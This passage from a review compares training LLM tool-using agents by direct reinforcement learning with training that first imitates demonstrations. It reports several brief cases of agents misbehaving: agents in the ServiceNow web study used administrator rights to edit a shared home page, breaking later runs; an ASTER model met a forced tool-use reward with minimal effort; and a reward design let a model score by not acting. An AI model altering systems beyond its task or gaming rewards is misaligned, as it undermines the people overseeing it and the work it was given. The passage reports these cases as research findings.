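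Having only one tool may also matter. In direct RL runs without credit for valid calls, the researchers gave the agent extra tools like those in ToolTrain. Overlap fell from 24.3% with one tool to 21.4% with three and 13.7% with four, which is lower than the untrained agent's score with one tool. These results suggest that direct RL works less well as the number of tools grows, which could explain much of the disagreement with ToolTrain. They don't show that SFT would have helped, because none of the runs had a cold start.

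The two projects also tested different kinds of cold start. ToolTrain's examples came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger model. Zhang, Duan and colleagues describe their SFT phase elsewhere as rejection-sampled fine-tuning, which they define as training on trajectories the agent generated itself. They also say they used no closed-source teacher, so the model was apparently imitating its own better attempts. Such examples can make existing behaviour more consistent, but RL could find most of what they contain by sampling from the same model.

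RepoNavigator is good evidence that direct RL can be enough for an agent with one well-chosen tool and a helpful reward. It is weak evidence that a cold start does harm, and it provides little evidence about the effect of demonstrations from a stronger model.

### Long web searches

The case for a cold start looks stronger when an agent has to search for a long time. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B to answer difficult questions using tools to search the web and open pages. They built the questions from linked Wikipedia entries and made the clues vaguer, for example by changing "Albert Einstein" to "a famous physicist" and "1992" to "early 1990s". On a sample of these questions, OpenAI's o3 made about 20 tool calls per question.

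The cold start used 14,000 trajectories from o3. OpenAI does not reveal o3's reasoning, so the researchers had o3 write short explanations to go between the tool calls. The RL phase used a sparse reward. The table shows accuracy on three web research tests and the average number of tool calls per question.

| Test | Untrained | Direct RL | SFT, then RL | Calls after direct RL | Calls after SFT and RL |
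|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% | 9.7 | 33.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 10.4% | 15.8% | 18.7% | 8.2 | 20.4 |
| Xbench-DS | 20.0% | 33.3% | 35.3% | 6.8 | 16.5 |

(The untrained scores come from the main results, where the finished agent reached 15.3% on BrowseComp instead of 10.0%. The test conditions or the amount of training evidently differed, so these scores are only a rough baseline.)

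Zhang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that SFT is "indispensable" for this kind of agent. Their training curves partly support this, since the reward rose little without SFT. The model learned to call its tools more often but kept repeating the same queries. After an SFT cold start, it tried different queries and repeated them less as RL went on.

The test scores are less one-sided. On Xbench-DS, direct RL came within 2 points of the version with a cold start while making fewer than half as many tool calls. The gap was large only on BrowseComp, where the successful agent made more than 30 calls per question. A cold start seems to have been most useful for teaching the model to keep searching, and many questions on the easier tests did not require that.

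The choice of training questions also favoured the cold start. The researchers had the fine-tuned model attempt each candidate question four times and kept those it answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. These questions were suitably difficult for the fine-tuned model but probably too hard for the untrained one. Direct RL might have done better on questions chosen to suit its own starting model.

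The quality of the search tool mattered about as much as the cold start. The researchers trained an agent with a cold start and a simpler tool that searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, then tested it with the better tool. It scored 33.0% on Xbench-DS and 14.3% on BrowseComp-ZH. Direct RL with the better tool throughout scored slightly higher on both, but lower on BrowseComp (3.0% against 6.7%).

### A run that learned nothing

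The most extreme result comes from safety research. An agent can often complete a task with either a narrow tool or a more powerful one, such as an administrator's override, that puts more at risk. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to prefer the narrow tools. Each training task offers three tools of each kind, and any of the six can do the job. The narrow tools return a temporary error on the first call and work on the second. The powerful tools work immediately, which gives the agent an incentive to use them.

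The main part of the reward takes one of four values:

- 1 if the agent completes the task with narrow tools only
- 0.3 if it tries all three narrow tools before using a powerful one
- −1 if it uses a powerful tool sooner than that
- 0.1 in all other cases

When Yang and colleagues applied RL directly to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward soon fell to nearly zero and stayed there. After a cold start on 1,994 trajectories generated by a much larger Qwen model, the same RL procedure brought the reward close to its maximum. They suggest that without the cold start, the model could not reliably produce valid tool calls over several turns, so it rarely earned a reward.

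Of the five comparisons, only this one appears to support the learning claim, but the explanation is a hypothesis. The researchers call the starting model a "raw pretrained model", although it is a reasoning model that its developer had already trained extensively. Before any further training, it scored 67.5% on MetaTool, which tests a model's ability to decide when to use a tool and which one to choose. The model therefore already had some skill with tools, although making valid calls over several turns is harder than what MetaTool tests.

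The settings may have caused the failure instead. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model that has learned to reason at length. If the model reached the limit before calling a tool, it would receive a reward of 0.1 minus a length penalty of about 0.08. That leaves about 0.02, before other small adjustments, which matches the reported collapse. The cold start could have fixed this just by teaching the model to reason more briefly.

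The reward can also discourage tool use. If the model rarely succeeds with narrow tools and often uses powerful ones, it can improve its average score by doing nothing, since 0.1 is better than −1. Nobody has tested either explanation. Running direct RL with a higher token limit, or on one of the two other Qwen models in the project, would help show whether the model lacked the ability to learn.

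### Chemistry questions

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison because it covers all four versions of three models. The agents answer chemistry questions by calling specialised functions, 55 of which are available for this set of questions. Each question takes two to six calls, and later calls often depend on earlier results. For example, an agent might look up a compound's identification number and then use it to request the compound's molecular weight.

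Each question comes with a verified sequence of correct calls. For the cold start, the researchers turned 1,394 of these sequences into example trajectories that end with a complete written answer. The RL phase ran for 100 steps with a reward based on how well the agent's calls and their arguments matched the correct ones, with partial credit. The final answer did not affect the reward.

In the table, "Tool choice" is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the agent's calls that are right) and recall (the share of the necessary calls that it makes). "Answers" is the share of the 200 test questions on which GPT-4o-mini judged the agent's final answer correct.

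| Starting model | Measure | Untrained | SFT only | Direct RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tool choice | 85.6 | 93.5 | 92.1 | 95.8 |
| | Answers | 54.0% | 65.5% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Tool choice | 51.3 | 94.8 | 94.5 | 95.9 |
| | Answers | 24.5% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tool choice | 80.2 | 93.4 | 84.5 | 95.7 |
| | Answers | 53.0% | 65.5% | 57.0% | 68.0% |

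SFT alone beat direct RL on both measures for all three models, and combining the two gave the best tool choice every time. The difference in answers is partly due to the experimental design, because SFT showed the models how to write a complete answer and the RL reward did not encourage this. On Llama, RL after the cold start lowered the share of correct answers from 69.5% to 64.0%.

The scores for tool choice are a fairer comparison, because both methods learned from the same correct calls. On these scores, the cold start added 1.5 points to the RL result on Llama, 3.7 on Qwen2.5-7B and 11.2 on Qwen3-4B. The overall starting score does not explain these differences, since Llama started far below the other two and gained least from the cold start.

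Recall, the share of necessary calls a model makes, offers a better explanation. Before training, Llama already made 85% of the necessary calls, but it also made so many unnecessary ones that only 37% of its calls were right. Direct RL raised this precision to 95%. Qwen3-4B's calls were mostly right, but it made only 74% of the necessary ones. Direct RL raised this to 77%, while SFT raised it to 93%. RL was thus much better at removing unnecessary calls than at adding missing ones, which fits the theory that RL depends on what the starting model already does. Three models are too few to establish the pattern, but InfoAgent's direct RL run also ended with too few tool calls.

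Dariani and colleagues also show how much a direct RL run can depend on the reward. Their first reward, tried on Qwen2.5-7B, gave credit for each necessary call and did not penalise unnecessary ones. The model learned to make 18 calls per question, although the average question needs about three, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without answering. A reward that penalised unnecessary calls solved the problem without any demonstrations. If the researchers had tried only the first reward, they might have reported that direct RL fails on this task.

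### Reports of declining tool use

ImagineAgent, a system for interpreting images, used tools less under direct RL, so its developers added SFT. It is sometimes used as an example of the decline a cold start should prevent. VepAgent has a similar history, and the two reports describe the decline in almost the same words. One may have borrowed from the other, or both from an earlier source, so it would be a mistake to count them as two independent observations.

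Direct RL does not always reduce tool use. InfoAgent learned to call its tools more often under direct RL, though less often than after a cold start. In the chemistry experiments, Qwen3-4B made slightly more of the necessary calls after direct RL than before.

### What might explain the different results

The table lists the conditions in the five main projects. Each project used a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

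| Agent | Tool calls per task | Tools | Reward | Untrained | Direct RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepoNavigator | up to 12 | one, for looking up definitions | partial credit for answers and valid calls | 15.5 | 26.4 | 25.8 |
| ToolTrain | several | six, for searching code | partial credit for ranking | 57.7 | 73.2 | 83.1 |
| InfoAgent (BrowseComp) | about 34 after SFT and RL | web search and browsing | 1 or 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
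| Low-privilege agent | up to 5 | six simulated tools per task | four levels, from −1 to 1 | – | reward near 0 | reward near maximum |
| Chemistry agent (Qwen2.5-7B) | 2 to 6 | 55 chemistry functions | partial credit for correct calls | 85.6 | 92.1 | 95.8 |

The cold start probably helps more on longer tasks. InfoAgent used the same model and training across its tests, and the cold start added 2 points on the test with the shortest searches and 7 on the test with the longest. But the untrained model also did worst on the questions with the longest searches, so the effect of length is hard to separate from that of the starting success rate. Length is clearly not the only factor, since the cold start made a large difference to Qwen3-4B on chemistry questions that take about three calls.

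Agents can sometimes learn to use unfamiliar tools without a cold start. The chemistry functions take specialised arguments, such as written codes for molecules, yet Llama trained directly with RL performed almost as well as the version first trained on demonstrations. RepoNavigator's results with extra tools suggest that the number of tools may matter more than how unusual they are.

Partial credit does not guarantee success either. Four of the five projects used it, including the one in which direct RL failed completely. Its usefulness depends on what the agent gets credit for. RepoNavigator's reward encourages valid tool calls, which an agent needs to make progress, whereas the low-privilege agent could receive a reward of 0.1 without calling any tool.

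The source of the examples may also partly explain the results. In the four projects where the cold start helped, the examples came from a stronger model or from verified solutions, while in RepoNavigator they apparently came from the model itself. A cold start can only add to a model's abilities if the examples contain something new. However, Together AI's software agent did not improve under RL after SFT on trajectories from Claude, and Qian and colleagues found that reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 made their largest model worse at calling functions.

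### Why these comparisons can mislead

Even when two training runs differ only in whether they include the cold start, their shared settings can suit one better than the other. For example, RepoNavigator selected training tasks with the untrained model and found that direct RL performed better, while InfoAgent selected them with the fine-tuned model and got better results with the cold start. Each choice had a practical reason, but neither experiment gave both runs tasks of suitable difficulty.

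Developers also tend to tune the reward, the token limit and the algorithm until their preferred method works, then remove a phase for comparison without retuning the rest. Tuning can have a very large effect. The improvements to the RL algorithm in *SimpleTIR* raised the AIME 2024 score by about 30 points, far more than a cold start added to any test score in the table above.

The version with a cold start usually also gets more training. In the chemistry project, both versions had 100 steps of RL, but the cold-start version first had three passes through the SFT examples. *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* came closer to an equal comparison in its function-calling experiment, which divided a fixed set of examples between SFT and RL and found no difference.

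Most of the RL runs were short. RepoNavigator trained on about 4,000 tasks in batches of 128, which is about 31 steps. ToolTrain's 18,000 tasks amount to about 140 steps, and InfoAgent trained for about 220. By comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. A run as short as RepoNavigator's would have ended before Qwen2-7B began to learn the film quotation, so some of these gaps may only reflect how fast each version learns.

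Few projects repeat their training runs. Testing a finished model several times, as InfoAgent did for its main results, gives a more precise score for that model but does not show whether a second training run would produce an equally good one. This matters less for a gap of 10 points than for one of 0.68, but RL runs can also collapse by chance, and a single run does not show whether a collapse was due to chance or to an inability to learn.

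Finally, researchers choose which comparisons to publish, and the results tend to favour the method they are proposing. RepoNavigator's developers present training "directly from a pretrained model" as a main contribution, and they found that a cold start does not help. The developers of ToolTrain, InfoAgent and the low-privilege agent all use SFT followed by RL, and they found that a cold start helps. This does not imply dishonesty, since a group that found its cold start useless would probably drop it without mentioning it. This is less of a concern for the chemistry project, because its main claim, that one model can replace a more complicated system, does not depend on whether SFT or RL contributes more. Dariani and colleagues also report that on Llama their full method gave fewer correct answers than SFT alone.

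## Experiments that vary the amount and the kind of demonstration

An experiment that compares one cold start with direct RL tests only one set of examples and one amount of training on them. If the cold start doesn't help, the reason may be those examples or how long the model trained on them. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of agents that research questions on the web, reports that about half of the papers it tabulates skip the cold start, and that how long one should last is an open question. A few projects have studied that question by training the same agent several times with different amounts of imitation or different kinds of examples.

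### How long to imitate before starting RL

The most thorough of these experiments concerns agents that use websites by clicking, typing and choosing from menus. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) at ServiceNow trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to imitate successful trajectories from Llama 3.3 70B. They saved copies of the 8B model at regular intervals during SFT and continued training each copy with RL. They ran 1,370 configurations in total, varying ten settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

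They used two sets of tasks. MiniWoB++ consists of simple web pages on which an agent might pick a date or edit some text, usually in two to five steps. WorkArena uses real business software, where an agent fills in forms and orders equipment in three to ten steps. The reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task. The table shows success rates on new versions of the training tasks and includes results from a repeat of the experiment with Qwen models.

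| Student and test | Untrained | Direct RL | SFT only | SFT, then RL | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MiniWoB++ | 29.5% | 43.5% | 55.2% | 67.2% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, WorkArena | 8.3% | 8.0% | 28.4% | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MiniWoB++ | 32.8% | 52.5% | 57.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, WorkArena | 5.2% | 4.5% | 25.0% | 32.5% | 33.3% |

SFT followed by RL did best in every row and brought each student about level with its teacher. Direct RL worked on MiniWoB++ but achieved nothing on WorkArena. (For Qwen, the RL phase was rejection fine-tuning on the student's own successful attempts, which the researchers found more stable than GRPO.)

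Direct RL left the Llama student's success rate on WorkArena almost unchanged, at 8.3% before training and 8.0% after, according to the revised table by Vattikonda and colleagues. The first version of their study, published in July 2025 and still in circulation, lists 0.08 before training and 0.0 after direct RL in a table of percentages. The 0.08 was evidently a fraction, meaning 8%. A breakdown by task in the same version shows the untrained student succeeding on a few tasks in a quarter or more of its attempts, which an overall rate of 0.08% would rule out.

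This makes the failure more puzzling. If a model solved every task 8% of the time, about half of its groups of eight attempts would contain a success, which should be enough for RL to make progress. But the breakdown by task shows that the untrained student's successes came from a handful of tasks, and it never completed most of the others. This may explain why RL failed despite the student's respectable average success rate.

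Even the full method left 14 of the 33 WorkArena tasks completely unsolved. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the teacher's limitations and the sparse reward. If the teacher cannot do a task, the cold start provides no successful examples of it, so RL faces the same problem as it would without a cold start.

On MiniWoB++, SFT alone reached its highest score on unfamiliar tasks after about 11 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP here is 10^18 arithmetic operations). A student that switched to RL partway through SFT matched that score after about 6 exaFLOPs, or 55% of the compute. Both figures include the teacher's failed attempts. Switching worked best early in SFT, but not at the very beginning.

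The saving is relative to SFT alone, so it doesn't directly measure what a cold start saves over direct RL. Direct RL didn't match SFT alone on unfamiliar MiniWoB++ tasks, where the reported scores were 43.5% for direct RL, 56.7% for SFT and 63.3% for SFT followed by RL. For this model and these tasks, the evidence favours the ceiling claim, although longer direct RL runs might have narrowed the gap.

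### Direct RL needs different settings

Vattikonda and colleagues also searched separately for the best RL settings for the original instruct model and for two students with different amounts of SFT, and found that the best settings differed.

A curriculum that concentrated on tasks the model could partly do helped direct RL but hurt RL after SFT, probably because it made the fine-tuned model spend too much time on hard tasks. Error messages after invalid actions helped the instruct model but not the fine-tuned students, which made fewer such errors. The instruct model learned better from raw rewards than from GRPO's comparison within a group, while the opposite was true after SFT. Rules that keep each update small can stabilise a well-trained student, but they slowed learning in a model with little or no SFT.

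A researcher who removes the cold start from a working recipe will therefore probably run direct RL with unsuitable settings. The scores in the table are less open to this objection than most, because Vattikonda and colleagues selected the runs from a wide random search. The compute comparison is more open to it, because all its runs used the same compromise settings, without a curriculum.

Some uncertainty remains because a random search can miss good combinations, as the researchers acknowledge, and because the compute comparison averages the best two of ten RL trials. The environment also changed during long runs, when some agents used their administrator rights to edit the WorkArena home page, adding a direct link to an order form. The changes persisted, and later agents failed because the page no longer looked as it should.

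### Too much imitation

*GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) varied only the number of passes through the demonstrations. Its agent is based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that can read images. The agent moves between screens of an invented app by clicking icons. The icons have random names and positions, so a model can't guess where each one leads. GPT-4o reached the target screen in less than 2% of its attempts.

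The developers trained the model on demonstrations for one to five passes, then started RL from each version. The one-pass version earned the lowest reward at first, but it improved fastest and levelled off at the highest reward. The developers attribute this to its more varied behaviour, which gave RL a wider range of attempts to learn from.

Every version had some SFT, so the experiment doesn't show how direct RL would have done. Unusually, the demonstrations included every single-click link in the app, even in the section reserved for testing, because the agent would otherwise have had to click at random. This kind of cold start gives the agent facts about the environment that it couldn't work out by reasoning, though it might discover them through long exploration.

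*SPEAR* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematics without tools. It split a fixed set of problems between SFT and RL, raising the SFT share in steps of 10%. Qwen3-4B did best when 30% of the problems went to SFT, and its results declined gradually beyond that. Because a larger SFT share left fewer problems for RL, part of the decline may come from having less RL.

More imitation does not always lead to a worse agent, however. In *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to answer questions about spreadsheets and databases by writing code, and varied the number of SFT passes through the demonstrations before RL. Models given more passes gained less from RL, but those that started RL with higher scores still finished with higher scores. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the agents acquired most of their knowledge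 during SFT and that RL mainly brought out what they already knew.

The two findings are compatible because an extra pass through the examples both raises the score from which RL starts and reduces how much RL can add. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the model still has to learn from the examples. Only the final score can therefore show whether the cold start has gone on too long, since the gain from RL can shrink even when the final score improves.

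### Demonstrations during RL

Qiao and colleagues also compared complete training methods, using 11,707 trajectories from DeepSeek-V3.1. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on three data analysis tests.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3% |
| Direct RL | 58.0% |
| SFT only | 62.5% |
| SFT, then RL | 63.4% |
| Cold start, then SFT and RL together | 68.1% |

Direct RL achieved about 90% of the improvement that SFT followed by RL did, which is impressive for a model that began at 11%. But this score makes direct RL look more reliable than it was. Both direct RL and SFT followed by RL were prone to collapse, so the researchers ran many trials and kept the checkpoint that did best on separate validation questions. In an exploratory run of direct RL, the reward for correct answers fell almost continuously.

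The best method keeps using the demonstrations after RL has begun. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses:

loss = γ × SFT loss + (1 − γ) × RL loss

The weight γ on imitation starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.05, so the model learns mostly from demonstrations at first and mostly from its own attempts later. When a group of attempts provides no learning signal, the model learns only from the demonstration.

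Tests without a cold start, using different imitation weights (γ), show that the amount of imitation matters throughout training. With γ fixed at 0.2, the reward rose unsteadily and then collapsed. With γ fixed at a high value, the reward rose briefly and then declined as the model became locked into its teacher's patterns. Training was stable only when γ decreased over time. This suggests that gradually reducing imitation can remedy some failures of both direct RL and RL after a cold start.

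### Equal data at six model sizes

In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) gave every training method the same amount of data. They trained six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public function-calling datasets. SFT alone and direct RL each used a whole dataset, while SFT followed by RL used half of the examples for each phase.

The collections differ in how many tool calls their examples need. In xLAM, every request needs at least one call, and more than half need several at once. In ToolACE, 56% of examples need no call, as do 73% in Glaive, which consists mostly of longer conversations. An answer counted as correct only if it reproduced all the reference calls. The RL reward used the same scoring program but gave partial credit.

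When the training and test data came from the same collection, SFT alone was best in 15 of 18 settings, direct RL in 2, and SFT followed by RL in 1. When they came from different collections, direct RL was best in 29 of 54 settings, SFT alone in 19, and SFT followed by RL in 6. The table shows scores averaged over the six model sizes for all three same-collection tests and two of the different-collection tests.

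| Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | SFT only | Direct RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | xLAM | 73.7% | 87.8% | 83.2% | 84.4% |
| ToolACE | ToolACE | 26.0% | 30.5% | 27.0% | 27.8% |
| Glaive | Glaive | 44.1% | 46.7% | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| Glaive | xLAM | 73.7% | 64.8% | 76.5% | 65.1% |
| ToolACE | xLAM | 73.7% | 75.3% | 62.6% | 62.0% |

Laskar and colleagues report that direct RL beat SFT by less than one point on average in the transfer tests, but some individual differences were very large and favored different methods. SFT on Glaive cut the 1.7-billion-parameter model's xLAM score from 68.1% to 43.5%, while direct RL on the same data raised it to 72.8%. With ToolACE, by contrast, direct RL cut the 4-billion-parameter model's xLAM score from 76.6% to 41.4%, while SFT left it almost unchanged. Direct RL may have done badly there because many ToolACE examples reward the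 model for making no call, which is never right in xLAM.

The transfer results also include 18 settings in which the model trained on a mixture of all three collections, so it had already seen data of the same type as the test data. In the other 36 settings, direct RL came first 25 times and led SFT by an average of 1.4 points.

The headline counts are weak evidence about cold starts, because the strongest competitor to direct RL was usually SFT with no RL afterwards. Of the two versions that end with RL, the one with a cold start beat direct RL in 12 of 18 settings on the collection used for training, even though it had half as much data for RL. On a different collection, direct RL won in 30 of 36 settings. The cold start seems to have taught the models behavior specific to the training collection that later RL did not remove.

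This fits Chu, Zhai and colleagues' finding that RL generalizes better than SFT to changed rules. It may also help explain why the Qwen models in *ToolRL* did worse on the main test with a cold start than without one.

How developers carry out SFT can matter as much as whether they do it. Laskar and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. When they instead updated all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model, its xLAM score fell from 88.0% to 80.4%, its ToolACE score from 30.4% to 22.8%, and its Glaive score from 47.6% to 44.1%. Direct RL beat all three of these lower scores, so the 4-billion-parameter comparison would have favoured RL if SFT had updated all the weights.

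The study doesn't equalise compute, and RL used far more per example. It also compares single responses with reference calls, without running the calls or letting the agent continue. Its results are useful for deciding how to divide a fixed set of function-calling examples between two methods, but they provide little evidence about long tasks, where a model may need to work out what to do after a call fails.

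### Interaction collapse

An agent can learn from RL and still abandon multi-turn tool use, a failure that *ASTER* calls "interaction collapse." Instead, the model works through the problem in its own reasoning and at most runs a short program at the end to check the answer.

To find out whether demonstrations prevent this, the developers trained one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, in five ways. The task was competition mathematics with a Python interpreter. Two of the runs had no cold start:

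- **Direct RL**, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.
- **Direct RL with forced tool use**, with a reward of 1 only if the answer was correct and the model had used the tool.

The other three began with SFT, each on a different set of demonstrations. The first set came from ReTool, whose developers replaced some of the calculations in written solutions with code. The second came from DemyAgent, Yu and colleagues' agent, and consisted of complete trajectories by a model specialised in coding. The third was *ASTER*'s own set of 45,000 trajectories by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Most of the ReTool and DemyAgent trajectories contain only one or two tool calls, while *ASTER*'s set includes many more long trajectories.

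Under plain direct RL, the model used the interpreter very little. Forcing it to use the tool increased the number of calls at first, but it often went back to reasoning by itself and adding a simple check. The ReTool version behaved much the same way and soon stopped improving. The DemyAgent version kept making about four calls per problem, but its accuracy levelled off too. Neither of these cold starts did better than direct RL. The version trained on *ASTER*'s own demonstrations kept using the tool heavily and was the most accurate throughout.

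GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the planning, coding and error handling of all five versions. It scored every version with a cold start above direct RL, including the two that were no more accurate than direct RL. Demonstrations can evidently make a model look more competent without making it more accurate.

The comparison of the three cold starts has a weakness, because *ASTER*'s set is much larger than DemyAgent's, which has about 3,000 trajectories. A second experiment addresses this by dividing *ASTER*'s trajectories by number of tool calls, training a model on each part, and giving each model the same RL.

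| Demonstrations used | Number of trajectories | Rank on AIME 2025 after RL |
|---|---|---|
| At least 9 tool calls | 4,000 | 1st |
| All trajectories | 45,000 | 2nd |
| At most 5 tool calls | 37,000 | 3rd |
| At most 1 tool call | 22,000 | 4th |

The smallest set gave the best result, so the number of trajectories can't explain the ranking. Training on 4,000 trajectories takes about a tenth as many steps as training on 45,000, but shorter SFT doesn't explain the ranking either, because among the other three sets the largest did best and the smallest did worst. The proportion of long interactions fits the whole ranking. Problems requiring nine or more calls may also be better training material for other reasons, such as being harder.

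*ASTER* presents both comparisons as training curves, which show how the versions rank more clearly than how much they differ. The comparisons cover only one model and one type of task.

### Getting worse before getting better

Before this training, the reasoning model scored 72.7% on AIME 2025 without tools. After SFT on the 4,000 long trajectories, it scored 54.6% with the interpreter. RL then raised the score to 85.0%, or 90.0% when the model could write longer answers. A smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 38.3% before training, 19.0% after SFT and 59.6% after RL.

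The drop helps to explain interaction collapse. At the start of RL, a reasoning model may do better when it ignores the interpreter than when it tries to use it, so rewarding correct answers discourages tool use. The tool helps only once the model is fairly skilled with it, and RL provides little incentive to practise until then. The cold start gets the model past this stage, with a temporary drop of 18 points.

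A developer who compared models just after SFT might have discarded this one. InfoAgent, the web research agent from the with-and-without experiments, followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Zhang and colleagues measured its accuracy on Xbench-DS at 28.0% after SFT alone, compared with 33.3% after direct RL. Once the cold-start version had also been trained with RL, it was ahead. The damage that SFT did to some models in *ToolRL* therefore does not by itself show that the demonstrations were useless, although in that case RL did not make up the loss.

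A fall in the number of tool calls isn't always a sign of collapse. *ASTER*'s best model made fewer calls during the first stage of RL, as it dropped redundant ones, and its accuracy rose. The number of calls increased again when the developers allowed longer answers.

The limit on tool calls during RL also affects performance. The developers trained two copies of a model from the same cold start, allowing one 10 calls per problem and the other 50. With up to 256 calls at test time, the 50-call copy scored 83.0% and the 10-call copy 77.7%. With only 2 calls, the 50-call copy scored 32.3% and the 10-call copy 51.5%. Demonstrations of long tool use are of limited value if RL, or the finished product, allows only short interactions.

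### Stitched and complete trajectories

ReTool's demonstrations were easy to make because they reused existing solutions. Suppose a written solution counts the whole numbers with a certain property by working through cases, and one step is a long multiplication. A stitched demonstration replaces the multiplication with a line of code and its result, but keeps the plan of someone who had no computer. A model that solved the problem with an interpreter might instead have written a loop to test every number, seen an error and corrected the code.

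Yu and colleagues compared the two types by training instruct models on each. The table shows the average accuracy on AIME 2025 with a code interpreter.

| Model | Untrained | SFT on stitched trajectories | SFT on complete trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.6% | 5.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 16.3% | 3.7% | 29.8% |

The stitched trajectories did not help the first model and made the second much worse. Training on the complete ones also raised the share of problems that the Qwen3 model solved at least once in 32 attempts to 72.9%, compared with 22.2% after the same kind of training on the stitched ones.

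Yu and colleagues argue that complete trajectories show when and why to use a tool, as well as how, because they include the analysis before a call, the checks on its result, and the change of plan when something goes wrong. A stitched trajectory mostly lacks these steps, because its author had already solved the problem by other means. But the two sets of trajectories may differ in other ways, such as the problems they cover or the quality of the model that wrote them, so how they were built may not explain the whole gap.

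These scores were measured before RL, and *ASTER* shows that such scores can mislead. In its comparison, which included RL, neither the ReTool set nor the complete trajectories of Yu and colleagues beat direct RL. Complete trajectories may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for a good cold start. They also need to be long enough to teach sustained tool use.

Qiao and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1 attempt each data-analysis question three times and kept the trajectories only if the answers agreed. Removing this filter lowered the scores after SFT on every test. Choosing the best of the agreeing trajectories worked about as well as choosing one at random. Keeping all of them worked better, though it also gave the model more data. Correct answers and a variety of methods seem to have mattered more than how polished each trajectory was.

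### Why reasoning models need the cold start more

Yu and colleagues found that a better reasoner can need more help than a weaker one. They applied direct RL to Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the same reasoning model that *ASTER* uses. It solved many of the mathematics problems from the beginning but hardly ever called the interpreter, and its number of calls fell to zero during RL.

This happened even though their reward included a bonus for tool use, which gave a correct answer 1 point plus 0.1 for each tool call, up to a limit. The model made so few calls that the bonus had almost nothing to reinforce. *ASTER*'s forced-tool run failed in a slightly different way. The model called the tool, but only with the least effort that met the requirement, since a reward for using a tool is easy to satisfy without learning to use it well.

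After SFT on complete trajectories, the reasoning model used the interpreter during RL and did much better than without SFT. Instruct models, unlike reasoning models, don't start out reasoning at great length, so they can develop reasoning and tool use together.

The need for a cold start also depends on whether the tool is optional. According to Yu and colleagues, reasoning models use a search engine when a question requires facts they don't have, as InfoAgent did under direct RL. In mathematics, they can often solve problems without a tool. Interaction collapse is mainly a danger on tasks that a model can already do fairly well without tools.

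Yu and colleagues recommend starting from instruct models, because their reasoning model only matched the instruct model after SFT and RL. *ASTER*'s results cast doubt on this advice. Its agent started from the same reasoning model and reached 85.0% on AIME 2025, while DemyAgent, which started from the instruct model of the same size, reached 70.0%. The RL data and settings also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the kind of demonstration. Still, the weakness Yu and colleagues saw may come from their short demonstrations rather than from reasoning models in general.

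The two projects also disagree about how often an agent should use its tools. Yu and colleagues observed that their best models, once trained, thought for longer and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. *ASTER* varied the demonstrations shown to a model before RL and found that those with many calls gave the best results. A model may need to see long interactions to learn how to recover from errors, but may make fewer calls once RL has taught it which ones are worthwhile.

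### What a single cold start can hide

*ASTER* compared five runs with the same model, task and RL procedure. One cold start clearly beat direct RL and two did not, so the benefit depended on which cold start was used. An experiment with only two runs could not have shown this. The developers could have reported that a cold start is useless for this model if they had tested only ReTool's demonstrations, or essential if they had tested only their own. Either report would have described its runs accurately but been wrong as a general claim.

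RepoNavigator's cold start apparently used the model's own trajectories, so its failure to improve on direct RL is evidence only about that type of demonstration. Together AI's four cold starts were a broader test, but a short one. The positive results from ToolTrain and the chemistry agent each show that one set of examples helped, but not how much of the benefit a smaller or different set would have provided.

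When a cold start appears to harm an agent, the cause may be that SFT went on for too long. This is a realistic possibility, since switching to RL early worked better than switching late in both *GUI Exploration Lab* and the ServiceNow study. A fair test of whether a cold start does harm therefore has to include a short one.

Developers can't tell from a simple measurement after SFT when to switch to RL. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, the version with the lowest reward at the start of RL finished highest, but in the data-analysis study the version that started highest also finished highest. To find out, developers have to start RL from several checkpoints and compare the results, as Vattikonda and colleagues did, and few can afford to do that with a large model.

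## What the cold start changes inside a training run

When a cold start does harm, the usual explanation is that imitation made the model's attempts too similar for RL to learn much from them. Most of the supporting measurements come from models that solve mathematics or programming problems without tools. RL without a cold start can also break down, and the most detailed study of this in agents attributes it to the format of tool calls rather than a lack of variety.

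### How imitation can narrow a model's attempts

SFT raises the probability of each token in a demonstration and lowers the combined probability of all the alternatives. After several passes through a single solution to each task, the model tends to reproduce that solution. Its entropy falls, and its attempts at a task more often all succeed or all fail, so more of GRPO's groups give no training signal.

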